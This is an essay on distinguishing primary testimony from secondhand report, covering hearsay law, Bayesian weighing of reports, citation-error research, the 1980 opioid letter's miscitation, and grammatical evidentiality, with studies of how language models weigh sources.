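# Whether language models distinguish primary testimony from secondhand report

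## What separates primary testimony from a secondhand report?

Testimony, in the philosopher's sense, is one person telling others something that they may then come to know. People learn much of what they know about history, science, politics and each other this way. Other people and newspapers usually repeat the testimony, and most of those who pass it on did not witness what they describe. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes both testimony and retellings, answer questions from it and write more of it. Whether they distinguish an original statement from its retellings matters to anyone who uses them to find something out.

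Suppose a nurse says in an interview that her ward ran out of oxygen on Tuesday. A newspaper reports that she said so. A website then states that the ward ran out of oxygen on Tuesday, without mentioning the nurse or the newspaper. A hurried reader would come away from all three believing the same thing, but each would have to be checked differently. Checking the nurse's statement would mean asking what happened on the ward, checking the newspaper's would mean getting the interview recording, and checking the website's would mean finding out where it got the claim.

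### Two claims in one sentence

The newspaper's sentence claims both that the nurse said the ward ran out of oxygen and that it did run out. Philosophers write these claims as "S said that p" and "p", and either can be true without the other. The nurse may have said it and been wrong. Or the ward may have run out, but she told the reporter only that supplies were low, and the reporter exaggerated. A recording of their conversation would settle only the first claim, while delivery logs and the other staff on shift could provide evidence only about the second.

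Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to move from "S said that p" to "p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two sides of the dispute. Reductionists, following David Hume, think the hearer needs positive reasons to trust the speaker, and that these reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think the hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel is a hard case for reductionists, since she seems entitled to believe the answer though she knows nothing about him. Non-reductionists have to explain why a reader who believes an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website seems gullible. So there is no agreed standard for how readily a person, or a model, should take the nurse's word. Both sides still need the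 hearer to notice whose word it is, because reasons for trust and for doubt usually concern particular speakers.

A text can pass the claim on in several forms, and the writer answers for something different in each.

| Form | In the oxygen case | What the writer answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Primary testimony | The nurse, in her own words: "We ran out on Tuesday" | That it happened, from her own knowledge |
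| Secondhand report | "A nurse said that her ward ran out on Tuesday" | That she said it |
| Bare repetition | "The ward ran out on Tuesday" | That it happened, on no stated basis |
| Citation | The same sentence with a reference to the newspaper | That it happened, and that the article supports it |

Primary testimony is a statement by someone who claims to know the matter directly, taken from that person's own words. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, counts a statement as testimony only if the speaker has the competence or authority to make it truly. Elizabeth Fricker sets no such condition. The definition here requires only a claim to know because her looser usage is more practical for sorting texts. It lets a reader classify an interview with a nurse, for example, before finding out whether the nurse was in a position to know.

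Primary testimony can also be wrong. *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) reprints notes in which the drafters of the US federal evidence rules list perception, memory and narration as the things to weigh in any witness. The nurse might have misread a gauge, mixed up Tuesday and Wednesday, or said "ran out" when she meant "nearly ran out". She might also be lying. A secondhand report carries all of these risks, plus the risk that the reporter makes similar mistakes or lies.

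Citing a work adds the claim that it supports the sentence, and human authors get this wrong often enough that researchers have counted the errors. It could easily happen in the oxygen case. If the website cited the newspaper for the flat statement that the ward ran out, the reference would be real and the article would be about the right event, but the article would support only the claim that the nurse said so. English marks this difference with phrases such as "she said" or "reportedly", while some other languages mark it in the grammar.

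The newspaper is a relay, meaning that it passes on a claim without adding an observation of its own. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), an experimental study of how language models weigh conflicting sources, builds its test cases from an original observer who produces a record and relays that carry the record onward. The path from the record to the final report is the report's lineage. A relay need not believe what it carries. Philosophers discuss a creationist teacher who teaches human evolution correctly from the textbook without believing it, and many of them argue that her pupils still come to know it. If they are right, a relay should be judged by its fidelity, which one can check in a language model without first deciding whether the model believes anything.

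### The historian's primary source

Historians use "primary source" to mean a document or object from the time under study, as opposed to later work that interprets it. The transcript of the nurse's interview is a primary source for what she said, whatever she based her words on. But if she was off duty on Tuesday and heard about the oxygen from a colleague, her account of the oxygen is a secondhand report, or a bare repetition if she did not mention the colleague. Using primary sources therefore does not ensure that a researcher finds primary testimony. The researcher still has to read the transcript to see how the speaker claims to know.

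Whether a source is primary also depends on the research question. The newspaper article is a primary source for a historian of the press, since it shows what the paper printed that week.

### What the law of hearsay adds

Courts have had to turn the difference between the two claims into working rules. US federal law, as reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Whether such a statement is hearsay therefore depends on what the party wants to prove with it.

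Suppose the hospital dismisses the nurse and she sues, arguing that it punished her for talking to the press. Her words in the interview are hearsay if her lawyer plays it to show that the oxygen ran out, but not if the lawyer plays it only to show that she talked, because then nobody has to decide whether what she said was true. The drafters' notes in Justia's *Rule 801* (2010) describe a similar real case, in which General Motors had cancelled a dealer's franchise and relied on customers' letters of complaint to show why. The letters mattered as the reason for the decision, whether or not the complaints were true.

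Rule 602 sets a matching limit on witnesses, who may testify only to matters of which they have personal knowledge. According to the committee note in Justia's *Rule 602* (2012), someone who heard a statement may testify that it was made, but not to its subject matter. The reporter could therefore tell the court what the nurse said, but not that the ward ran out. The newspaper article is one step further removed. As proof of the shortage, it contains two statements, the nurse's that the shortage happened and the paper's that she said so. Under Justia's *Rule 805. Hearsay Within Hearsay*, each needs its own exception before the court may hear the two together.

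The legal category of hearsay, however, can include first-hand accounts. The nurse's interview is first-hand, but it is hearsay if a party uses it to prove the shortage, because she did not give it in court, where the other side could question her. An amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered to take effect on December 1, 2026 shows how much weight the law puts on questioning. Before the amendment, a witness's earlier statement that contradicted the testimony avoided the hearsay label only if the witness had made it under oath. Under the amendment, the statement needs no oath, provided that the witness testifies and faces cross-examination about it. The amendment does not change the definition of hearsay, which applies only to statements by persons. On the definition's plain wording, then, any testimony in a language model's output is the statement of a person further back in the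 chain, never of the model.

### How far a report should move a reader

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a report is worth. Let R be the event that a particular report appears. Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

odds of p given R = prior odds of p × [ P(R if p is true) ÷ P(R if p is false) ]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

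Invented numbers can illustrate the oxygen case. Before hearing the interview, a reader puts the odds that the ward ran out at 1 to 10, or about 9%. There is a 60% chance that the nurse would say so in the interview if it did run out, and a 3% chance if it did not. The nurse's statement is therefore 20 times as likely if the ward ran out, so hearing it raises the reader's odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

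Now suppose the reader sees only the newspaper, which prints that the nurse said the ward ran out of oxygen nine times in ten when she did say so, and one time in twenty when she did not. The report would then appear with a probability of 0.56 if the ward ran out (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) and 0.0755 if it did not (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.05). The ratio falls to about 7.4 and the reader ends up at 43%. An error rate of 5% in the relay cuts the likelihood ratio by almost two thirds because the nurse so seldom makes the claim falsely. When the oxygen held out, most of the reports that it failed would be the newspaper's mistakes.

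If the website would have copied the story whether or not it was true, it adds no evidence for someone who has already read the paper. Someone who has seen only the website has nothing to put into the formula, because the page doesn't show who observed what or how many times the claim was passed on.

Researchers use the same arithmetic to judge language models. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition, and compares how far a model moves with how far it should move under Bayes' rule. In one test, Gemma and Qwen answered multiple-choice questions along with a hint from a source of stated reliability. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its hint should not affect the model's answer. A hint from a source that is right 0% of the time should make the model less likely to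 choose the hinted answer. Both models moved substantially towards the hinted answer in both conditions.

A source's stated reliability is itself a claim that someone has to vouch for, though. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached stated reliabilities to misleading hints, and notes that these percentages were sentences in the prompt, which the models could not check against any record of the source. Gemma adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt called the source 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when it said 90%. That may be reasonable, since the models had only the prompt to go on.

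### Where a language model meets a claim

A language model predicts what is likely to come next in a text. During training, its developer adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the words that actually come next in a huge body of text more probable. The trained model has these weights but no copy of the documents. If the oxygen story appeared in the training text as an interview, a news report and a bare statement, all three affected the same weights, and training does not guarantee that the model will still link the claim to the nurse.

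After training a model on a huge body of text, developers train it further on much smaller sets of examples. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced one familiar sentence, the model's denial that it is conscious, through these stages. The denial was almost absent from the initial text but frequent in the small set of example dialogues used later. A sentence that sounds like common knowledge can therefore come from a fairly small, deliberate selection, and a reader can't tell this from the sentence alone.

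Claims also reach a model through the prompt, which is all the text the model is given when it answers, including instructions, the user's question and any pasted documents. The model has the exact wording of any attribution in the prompt. In retrieval, software searches the web or a database and adds the pages it finds to the prompt. Results from other tools, such as a calculator or a company's records, arrive the same way. A research agent is a system that repeats this process many times, using a model to search, read and finally write a report with citations. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, describes the resulting long prompts as sequences of sentences that strengthen, weaken or report evidence about some belief.

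A sensible reader may treat a claim differently depending on how it reached them. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly tested models by telling them that a certain source had made a certain claim, and found them poor at weighing sources by reliability. As the paper points out, that wording resembles a user passing on hearsay, and a cautious model might discount all such claims equally. The researchers therefore tried two other wordings, one stating that the model had searched the web and verified what the source said, and the other presenting the claim as a search result. The models still weighed sources poorly, which rules out the phrase "a source said" as the explanation. But neither wording involved a real search, so the result tells us less about models that fetch pages themselves.

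A reader can trace a human claim back to whoever said it first. "A language model severs that chain," according to *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026), which adds that citations restore part of it, although a fabricated reference looks exactly like a real one. "Severs" fits an answer drawn from the model's weights, where the reader has no page to open, but it is too strong for retrieval, where the page exists and the reader can check it if the model's text leads back to it.

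### Recognition, use and marking

To ask whether a model tracks the difference between testimony and report is to ask about three abilities, and each needs its own test.

Recognition is the ability to state a claim's origin correctly when asked. A researcher can test it by giving the model the newspaper article, asking who says that the ward ran out, and checking whether it names the nurse.

Use is the effect of the origin on the model's judgement. To measure it, an experimenter keeps the content fixed, changes the origin, and compares the model's answers. Jhang introduces the same sentence once with "Here is something else you learned" and once with "Someone said that", and compares how much each version changes the probability the model gives to a separate hypothesis. Such a test can show whether the wording affects the model's answer, but not whether the probability changed by the right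 amount. Jhang makes no claim about the right amount, since the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should change the probability.

A model marks a claim when its own text shows where the claim came from. For example, a summary of the week's news from a hospital would mark a nurse's claim by attributing it to the nurse.

A model can identify the more reliable source without relying on it. Zhang and colleagues gave models two contradictory sources, one with a better track record than the other, and then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no net effect on its choices, whereas GPT-6 Sol identified the better source and switched sides every time. Once a trusted record settled the facts, both models answered every question correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference. *Evidence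 Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can also represent a distinction internally without that distinction affecting its final decision.

The opposite failure is also possible. A model might give less weight to any sentence containing "reportedly" merely because of the contexts in which that word appears in its training text, and still be unable to identify who did the reporting.

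Marking where a claim came from is a separate ability from identifying the source's role and weighing its word. A model may do both of those well with the nurse and still drop "a nurse said" because the user asked for one short sentence. Another may add "reportedly" to everything it writes, including what it read in the hospital's own delivery logs. Zhang and colleagues score answers and choices, so they don't measure marking, even though it determines what the next reader is told. If the summary states flatly that the ward ran out on Tuesday, that reader can't tell that the claim came from a nurse and is in the same position as the website's readers.

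## How much is lost when people pass a claim on?

People often pass on claims inaccurately, and their record is the natural standard for judging language models that pass on claims. The classic argument that a claim weakens as people pass it on comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, published in the late seventeenth century. Locke started from a rule of the English courts, which accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible its witnesses. He thought testimony worked the same way. A credible man who vouches for what he knows gives good proof, a second man who repeats his report gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats the second gives weaker proof still.

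Locke argued against people who treated an opinion as more certain because many writers had repeated it over the centuries. He answered that "No probability can rise higher than its first original." He wrote that writers misquote out of passion, self-interest, carelessness or misunderstanding, and that anyone who has checked a few citations knows how little a quotation is worth when the original is missing.

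### The arithmetic of a chain

A simple model puts numbers on Locke's argument. Suppose that a claim can only be "yes" or "no" and that it passes through n people in turn. Each person passes on what they received correctly with probability r and otherwise turns it into its opposite, and a mistake by one person has no bearing on whether the next makes one. Let p(n) be the probability that the nth report matches the original statement. The next report will match it if the nth report was right and the next person repeats it faithfully, or if the nth report was wrong and the next person happens to flip it back:

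p(n+1) = r × p(n) + (1 − r) × (1 − p(n))

Subtracting ½ from both sides and rearranging gives:

p(n+1) − ½ = (2r − 1) × (p(n) − ½)

So each person shrinks the report's advantage over a coin toss by the same factor, 2r − 1. The original matches itself, which makes p(0) equal to 1, and the result is:

p(n) = ½ × (1 + (2r − 1)^n)

If each person is right nine times in ten, the factor is 0.8. Assuming the original statement was true, the third column below gives the likelihood ratio, which measured a report's worth in the oxygen example. The last column drops the assumption that a second mistake can undo the first.

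| Links | Chance that the last report is right | Likelihood ratio | Chance if mistakes never cancel (r^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 4.6 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 3.1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.35 |

Two extra links cut the report's evidential value by about two thirds, and after ten links almost none is left. The formula also reproduces Locke's ceiling. If the original witness is right with probability q, the last report is right with probability ½ × (1 + (2q − 1)(2r − 1)^n). This can't exceed q as long as the witness and the relays do better than chance.

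Most of the assumptions fail in practice. Few claims are simply yes or no. A number or a description of patients can go wrong in many ways, and a second mistake will rarely restore the original, so the last column is usually more realistic. People's mistakes also tend to make claims stronger, because a strong claim is more useful to a writer than a weak one. Someone in the middle of a chain can also go back to the original, which makes the chain one link long again.

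Reports of a claim also lose independence when writers copy one another. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) examines misprints in reference lists. When many papers give the same wrong page number for a source, most of the writers probably copied the reference from another paper's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury use these repeated misprints to estimate that 70–90% of scientific citations are copied from other papers' reference lists. An author may copy a reference and still read the paper, so the estimate doesn't show how many cited works go unread. Copying word for word adds no new errors, but the repeated misprints show that it passes on existing ones.

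### One citation in six

When a writer cites a source for a claim, anyone can check the claim against the source, provided the source still exists. Researchers call it a quotation error when the source does not support the claim, whether or not the writer used quotation marks. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked a total of 32,074 quotations in medical texts against their sources. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong.

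About half of these were serious. In 8.0% of quotations, the source did not support the claim at all. An early study, for example, found authors claiming that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome and citing sources that never mention the syndrome. Minor errors made up 7.8%, such as writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another 5.3% were secondary quotations, in which an author cites a work, often a review, for a finding that it took from another source. These figures come from different subsets of the studies, so they do not add up to the total. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not fall over that time.

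Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) surveyed 2,648 researchers for *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* They showed each one a real citation of that researcher's work, in its paragraph, and 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate.

The near match with 16.9% is partly luck, because the answer depended heavily on the question. Only 62.4% of the authors said that their article fully supported the statement. Another 29.5% said it gave partial support, 6.5% said it was unrelated and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. By a strict standard, 37.6% of these citations were therefore faulty. Many authors were lenient, and 43.7% of those who thought the citation oversimplified their work still called it appropriate. The 8.1% share whose work was unrelated to the statement or contradicted it is probably the better comparison, and it is very close to the 8.0% rate of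 serious errors in medicine. The survey's obvious weakness is that only about 2% of its almost 128,000 invitations got a response. Wakeling and colleagues blame spam filters, but authors with a grievance may also have been keener to reply.

Estimates also differ because studies use different denominators. An article may cite the same reference several times. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, found that most earlier studies had counted the errors in all of these quotations but divided by the number of references. In the four studies that gave both numbers, there were 1.66 quotations for every reference. If a checker finds 25 errors in 166 quotations from 100 references, dividing by references gives a rate of 25%, while dividing by quotations gives 15%. Mogull recalculated the rate for 15 studies using the number of quotations and got 14.5%, where earlier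 reviews had reported 20–25%.

Baethge and Jergas now make a similar correction. Their 2015 review put the error rate at 25.4%, but the same 28 studies give 17.0% when they recalculate. However, 22 of the 46 studies they now include did not report how many quotations they had checked, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number from an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. The error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the rest. Without the adjustment, the 12.7% would be about 20%. If the two groups of studies are otherwise alike, the correction is too strong and the true rate is closer to one in five than one in six.

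| Study | Who judged | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Researchers, 46 medical studies | Any error of content; often secondary quotation too | 16.9% |
| Mogull | Researchers, 15 medical studies | Errors of content; secondary quotation separate where possible | 14.5% |
| Wakeling and colleagues | The cited authors, all fields | Author disagrees that the citation is appropriate | 16.6% |
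| Wakeling and colleagues | The same authors | Anything short of full support | 37.6% |

Citations are no more accurate in other fields. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations in prominent journals and found errors in 25%. A single work can be misquoted far more often. Wakeling and colleagues describe a study by Stang and others, who examined quotations of a commentary that criticised a scale for rating the quality of medical studies. Of the indirect quotations, 98% presented the commentary as support for the scale.

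Citation errors are not reliably corrected. Only 11.3% of the surveyed authors had ever acted on an inappropriate citation of their work, usually by writing to the person who made it, and several said that nothing came of it. The errors stay in print, where other writers can copy them and language models can learn from them. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate of the human error rate may be among the last that are largely free of AI's influence.

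### Measuring a second link

These rates describe one link in a chain of citations. If 8% of citations seriously misrepresent their source, and errors are independent and never cancel, then 85% of claims would pass through two links without serious misrepresentation, and 78% would pass through three. These percentages are extrapolations, and actual chains are harder to study.

Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, made the largest attempt to measure this loss. They matched about 13 million sentences reporting a finding with the closest sentence in the cited paper. A trained model scored each pair of sentences from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones, and most scored around 3.5. To look for loss along the chain, the researchers compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by year and field, that reported the same claim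 from the same original. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original.

The papers that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower. Among these papers, scores were lower when the intermediary had reported the original less faithfully, as one would expect if authors pick up an intermediary's mistakes.

A difference of 0.06 on a five-point scale is tiny, and the design could understate or overstate the loss. An author who read only the intermediary but cited only the original would be counted in the comparison group, hiding part of the loss. An author who draws on two papers may be combining their findings, which lowers the score without any mistake. Chen and colleagues say that a low score is not the same as a miscitation. They also found that authors reported findings more faithfully when the cited paper was free to read, recent, in their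 own field, or their own work, which fits the idea that contact with the source matters.

### Five sentences about addiction

An average is a poor guide to how badly a chain of retellings can distort a claim. In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, in which Porter and Jick (1980) described their review of the files of 39,946 hospital patients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction is rare in such patients despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals, but did not report how long the patients took the drugs or what happened to them after they went home. According to CBS News, David Juurlink of the University of Toronto said that hospital databases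 were then too limited to rule out further cases, including any that came to light after discharge.

The letter has no data on what happens to people who take opioids at home for months or years, which is what doctors who treat chronic pain need to know. Leung et al. (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, traced how later writers used it anyway. They found 608 citations up to March 2017, with a marked rise after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Comparable letters from the same months had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers judged each citation independently. Of the citing articles, 72.2% used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 80.8% did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

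The wording also changed. CBS News quotes one citing text as stating that a group of pain patients with no history of abuse "is literally at no risk for addiction", although the letter had reported four cases. The Wikipedia article *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics* reports that, outside the journals, *Scientific American* called the letter an "extensive study" in 1990 and *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001. It adds that Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, trained its sales staff to say that less than one percent of patients on the drug became addicted, with the letter as the source. Four in 11,882 is less than one percent, but the company applied the figure to a different group of patients.

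The chain formula assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely, but the misquotations here all made the evidence look stronger. It also predicts the most loss in long chains, whereas most of this damage needed only one link, from the letter to an article that left out the hospital setting. How much harm followed is less certain. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis, but they counted citations and did not test what led doctors to prescribe opioids.

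Even people who wrote about the letter's misuse made new mistakes. *The opioid epidemic*, a 2017 paper, states that the four patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", which would have required follow-up that Porter and Jick did not report. BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* says that about 80% of the citations used the letter uncritically to justify the drugs. That merges two figures: the 80.8% that did not mention the patients were in hospital, and the 72.2% that cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare. The story also counts 183,000 overdose deaths from 1990, but Leung and colleagues counted them from 1999.

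### How a network of citations built a belief

In the opioid case, many writers misused one source. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations across a whole literature. The papers addressed the claim that β amyloid, a protein known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and damages them. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim and classified each of the 675 citations between them as supportive, neutral or critical.

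Ten of the most important papers contained data on whether the protein was present. Four supported the claim, but they all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. Later papers cited the ten papers 214 times, and 94% of those citations went to the four that supported the claim.

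Reviews then multiplied the support. Greenberg counted citation paths, the routes a reader can follow from one paper to the next through their citations. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths, and 95% of them ran through four review papers from a single research group, none of which contained new data on the claim. The critical findings had 28 paths. The share that ran through the four reviews is more informative than the total, which greatly exaggerates how many people endorsed the claim. Path counts grow explosively because a paper that cites a review gains every path the review already has.

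Some citations changed the claims they passed on. One study had found no trace of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths. In another case, an early paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it but stated as fact that they come first. Across 27 papers that made some version of this claim, 24% of the supporting citations led to papers that did not discuss timing.

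To measure the effect of neglecting contrary data, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who made the claim also acknowledged the critical findings. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities. The actual claim had spread almost entirely without new evidence, and people treated copies as independent support, which is the inverted rule of probability that Locke complained of.

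Greenberg tested how the belief spread, not whether it was true, and he had to judge what each passage meant, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers. Researchers continued to argue about the disease. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) state in the subtitle of *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that the inflammation comes before the degeneration. Greenberg's own paper was also distorted when it was passed on. Ten days after it appeared, the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) wrongly reported that the disputed belief concerned the muscles of Alzheimer's patients.

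### When the secondhand report is better

Despite these losses, a careful reader should sometimes prefer a secondhand report to the original. Most doctors, for example, would rightly choose a good review of a treatment over the first small trial of it.

A review can be more reliable than any of the studies it summarizes if their errors are independent. Suppose that three studies of the same yes-or-no question each have an 80% chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. A reviewer who goes with the majority will be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Even if the reviewer misreports that verdict one time in twenty, the review will be right 85.6% of the time, which is still better than any single study. If all three studies rest on the same data and share the same errors, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. With the same rate of misreporting, the review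 will be right 77% of the time, so a reader would do better with any one of the studies.

This objection doesn't apply to Locke's rule, because he limited it to claims that have "no other evidence than the single testimony of one only witness", and a review of several studies rests on more than one witness. The objection does refute a cruder rule, that the text closest to the event is always the best one to believe.

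A reviewer can also correct an original study without making new observations. Mogull lowered the estimated error rate by going back to the raw counts in earlier studies and dividing by the right number, so his review gives a better figure than those studies do.

A systematic search also helps. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, recalls that she used to cite three twin studies in her talks that all found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two she left out a fourth study with very different results, though she knew about it and had even collaborated with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review. Someone who relied on her talks would have missed the contrary result, as would someone who read only one of the three original papers.

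Reviews can also reveal that a much-repeated idea lacks empirical support. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, examined the idea that patients who appear addicted to opioids may simply be getting too little pain relief. They found 224 articles that discussed it. Only 18 had contributed to the idea or questioned it, on anecdotal or theoretical grounds, and none had tested it empirically, which a reader could not have learned from any one of the articles.

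But the four papers that carried 95% of Greenberg's paths were also reviews, and they repeated the supportive findings and left out the contrary ones, so readers can't rely on the label "review". By contrast, writing her review made Bishop look for what she had been omitting. A relay adds value when its author compares independent reports, looks for contrary ones or checks the original's reasoning, and it helps if readers can see which of these the author did. An author who only restates a finding can make it easier to find or understand, but every change to its content is a loss.

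That also explains why researchers disagree about secondary quotation. Baethge and Jergas note that many count it as an error, since the reader does not find the original claim and the wrong people get the credit. Mogull keeps it separate because the claim may be accurate. Both positions make sense. A review is the original source for a conclusion its author reached by comparing studies, but citing it for a patient count from one of those studies puts an extra step between the reader and the source without any benefit.

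In the oxygen case, a reporter might check the nurse's account against the hospital's delivery logs and find that the shortage was on Wednesday. The article would then be a better source than the interview.

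## How do languages mark hearsay, and can models use the marks?

A reader can allow for the weaknesses of a secondhand report only if the text shows that it is secondhand. English lets the writer choose whether to show this. Many other languages have evidential markers, which are words or endings that show how the speaker learned the information, and some require one in ordinary statements about the past. Linguists call this kind of marking evidentiality. It gives researchers a convenient way to test language models because suffixes are easy to count.

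Tariana, an Amazonian language, makes unusually fine distinctions. AnderBois (2014), in *On the exceptional status of reportative evidentials*, gives the example of a sentence meaning "José has played football", whose verb takes one of five endings depending on whether the speaker saw the game, heard it, inferred it, assumed it or was told about it. The most common classification of such markers comes from the linguist Thomas Willett. In the oxygen case it would work like this:

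| Evidence | Type | Subtype | How the speaker knows that the oxygen ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Attested | Seen, heard or otherwise sensed | She watched the gauge fall to zero |
| Indirect | Reported | Secondhand | The nurse who saw it told her |
| Indirect | Reported | Thirdhand | A colleague told her what the nurse had said |
| Indirect | Reported | Folklore | Everyone at the hospital tells the story |
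| Indirect | Inferring | From results | She found the cylinders empty |
| Indirect | Inferring | From reasoning | She knows that no delivery came that week |

Turkish has two past-tense endings, which linguists write as -DI and -mIş, with capitals for the sounds that change to fit the word. A nurse who watched the gauge would say *oksijen bitti*, "the oxygen ran out", and someone she told would say *oksijen bitmiş*. A colleague who came in later and found the cylinders empty would also say *bitmiş*, because -mIş covers inference as well as hearsay. Nor does Turkish use these endings to separate secondhand from thirdhand reports, which would give hearers a rough idea of how many people a claim had passed through.

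Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru, keeps the two apart. It has one marker for direct evidence (-mi), one for conjecture (-chá) and one for reports (-si, or -s after a vowel). In a sentence that AnderBois takes from the linguist Martina Faller, the report marker is on the first word:

| Pay-kuna-**s** | ñoqa-man-qa | qulqi-ta | muntu-ntin-pi | saqiy-wa-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they-**REPORT** | to me | money | in a heap | leave me |

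The whole means "They leave me a lot of money, I'm told."

English speakers need separate words to mark hearsay, such as "I hear", "according to the nurse", or the adverbs "reportedly", "allegedly" and "supposedly". *Reportive evidentials in English and Lithuanian* compares these adverbs with their Lithuanian counterparts. Mélac (2022), in *The grammaticalization of evidentiality in English*, argues that evidentiality is a universal function of language and is therefore present in English too. But English speakers can leave it out, and Tosun (2024), in *Machine translation*, notes that they express it less consistently than Turkish speakers do.

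A hearsay marker also conveys less than an attribution. Bary and Maier (2021), in *The landscape of speech reporting*, point out that "She said that she was innocent" describes an act of speaking. A speaker can add when she said it and in what tone, and a listener can object that she would never say that. The Dutch verb *schijnen*, roughly "reportedly", doesn't allow such additions. *Marie schijnt zwanger te zijn* means that Marie is reportedly pregnant, and has no place to name the source. Likewise, a reader who meets *bitmiş* learns that the speaker didn't see the oxygen run out, but can't tell from the marker that the report came from the nurse.

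### Source, commitment or both

Linguists disagree about whether evidential markers show the source of the information or speaker commitment, which is how far the speaker vouches for the claim. Many accounts combine the two.

According to Tosun, research finds that statements with a non-firsthand marker suggest less certainty. This makes sense, since people usually trust what they see over what they hear from others. But AnderBois describes two rival scales, one with reports below inferences and one with reports above them, and repeats Faller's argument that no ranking of evidence types can hold for every topic. For example, if the question is whether Maribel wants to go to São Paulo this summer, a report from Maribel is better evidence than anything the speaker could see.

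Specialists in Turkish have a similar dispute about -DI. Some think it means the speaker has direct evidence. Others think it only marks past tense, and that hearers assume direct evidence unless something suggests otherwise.

### Reporting a claim one rejects

A Quechua speaker can mark a claim as a report and then deny it. In one example, the speaker says that she reportedly receives a lot of money, then adds that this is not true and that she doesn't get one cent. Quechua's other evidential markers don't allow this. A speaker can't use the conjecture marker to say that the keys may be in her backpack and then add that they are not there. AnderBois found that speakers of more than 20 languages, including Finnish, Estonian and Tagalog, can deny reports in the same way.

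Faller explains this by the meaning of the Quechua marker -si. She argues that a speaker who uses it presents what someone else asserted without asserting it herself. AnderBois thinks that report markers work like other evidential markers. A speaker who uses any of them commits herself to having that kind of evidence and proposes that the conversation go on as if the claim were true. But a report brings in another person's point of view, so in the right context hearers can attribute the proposal to that person instead of the speaker. When the speaker has seen or inferred something herself, hearers have no one else to attribute the proposal to.

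AnderBois has two good pieces of evidence. First, denials nearly always come with a phrase such as "in fact" or "I don't believe it", which makes the change of viewpoint clear. In Dutch, "Anneloes is reportedly at home, but she's not" sounds wrong, while "but I don't believe it" is fine. If the marker itself withheld commitment, the bare denial should work too, as it does after "she said". Second, the Turkish ending -mIş marks both reports and inferences. Someone who heard that Sinan fell off his bike can say so with -mIş and then deny it, but someone who inferred the fall from seeing him get up off the ground can't.

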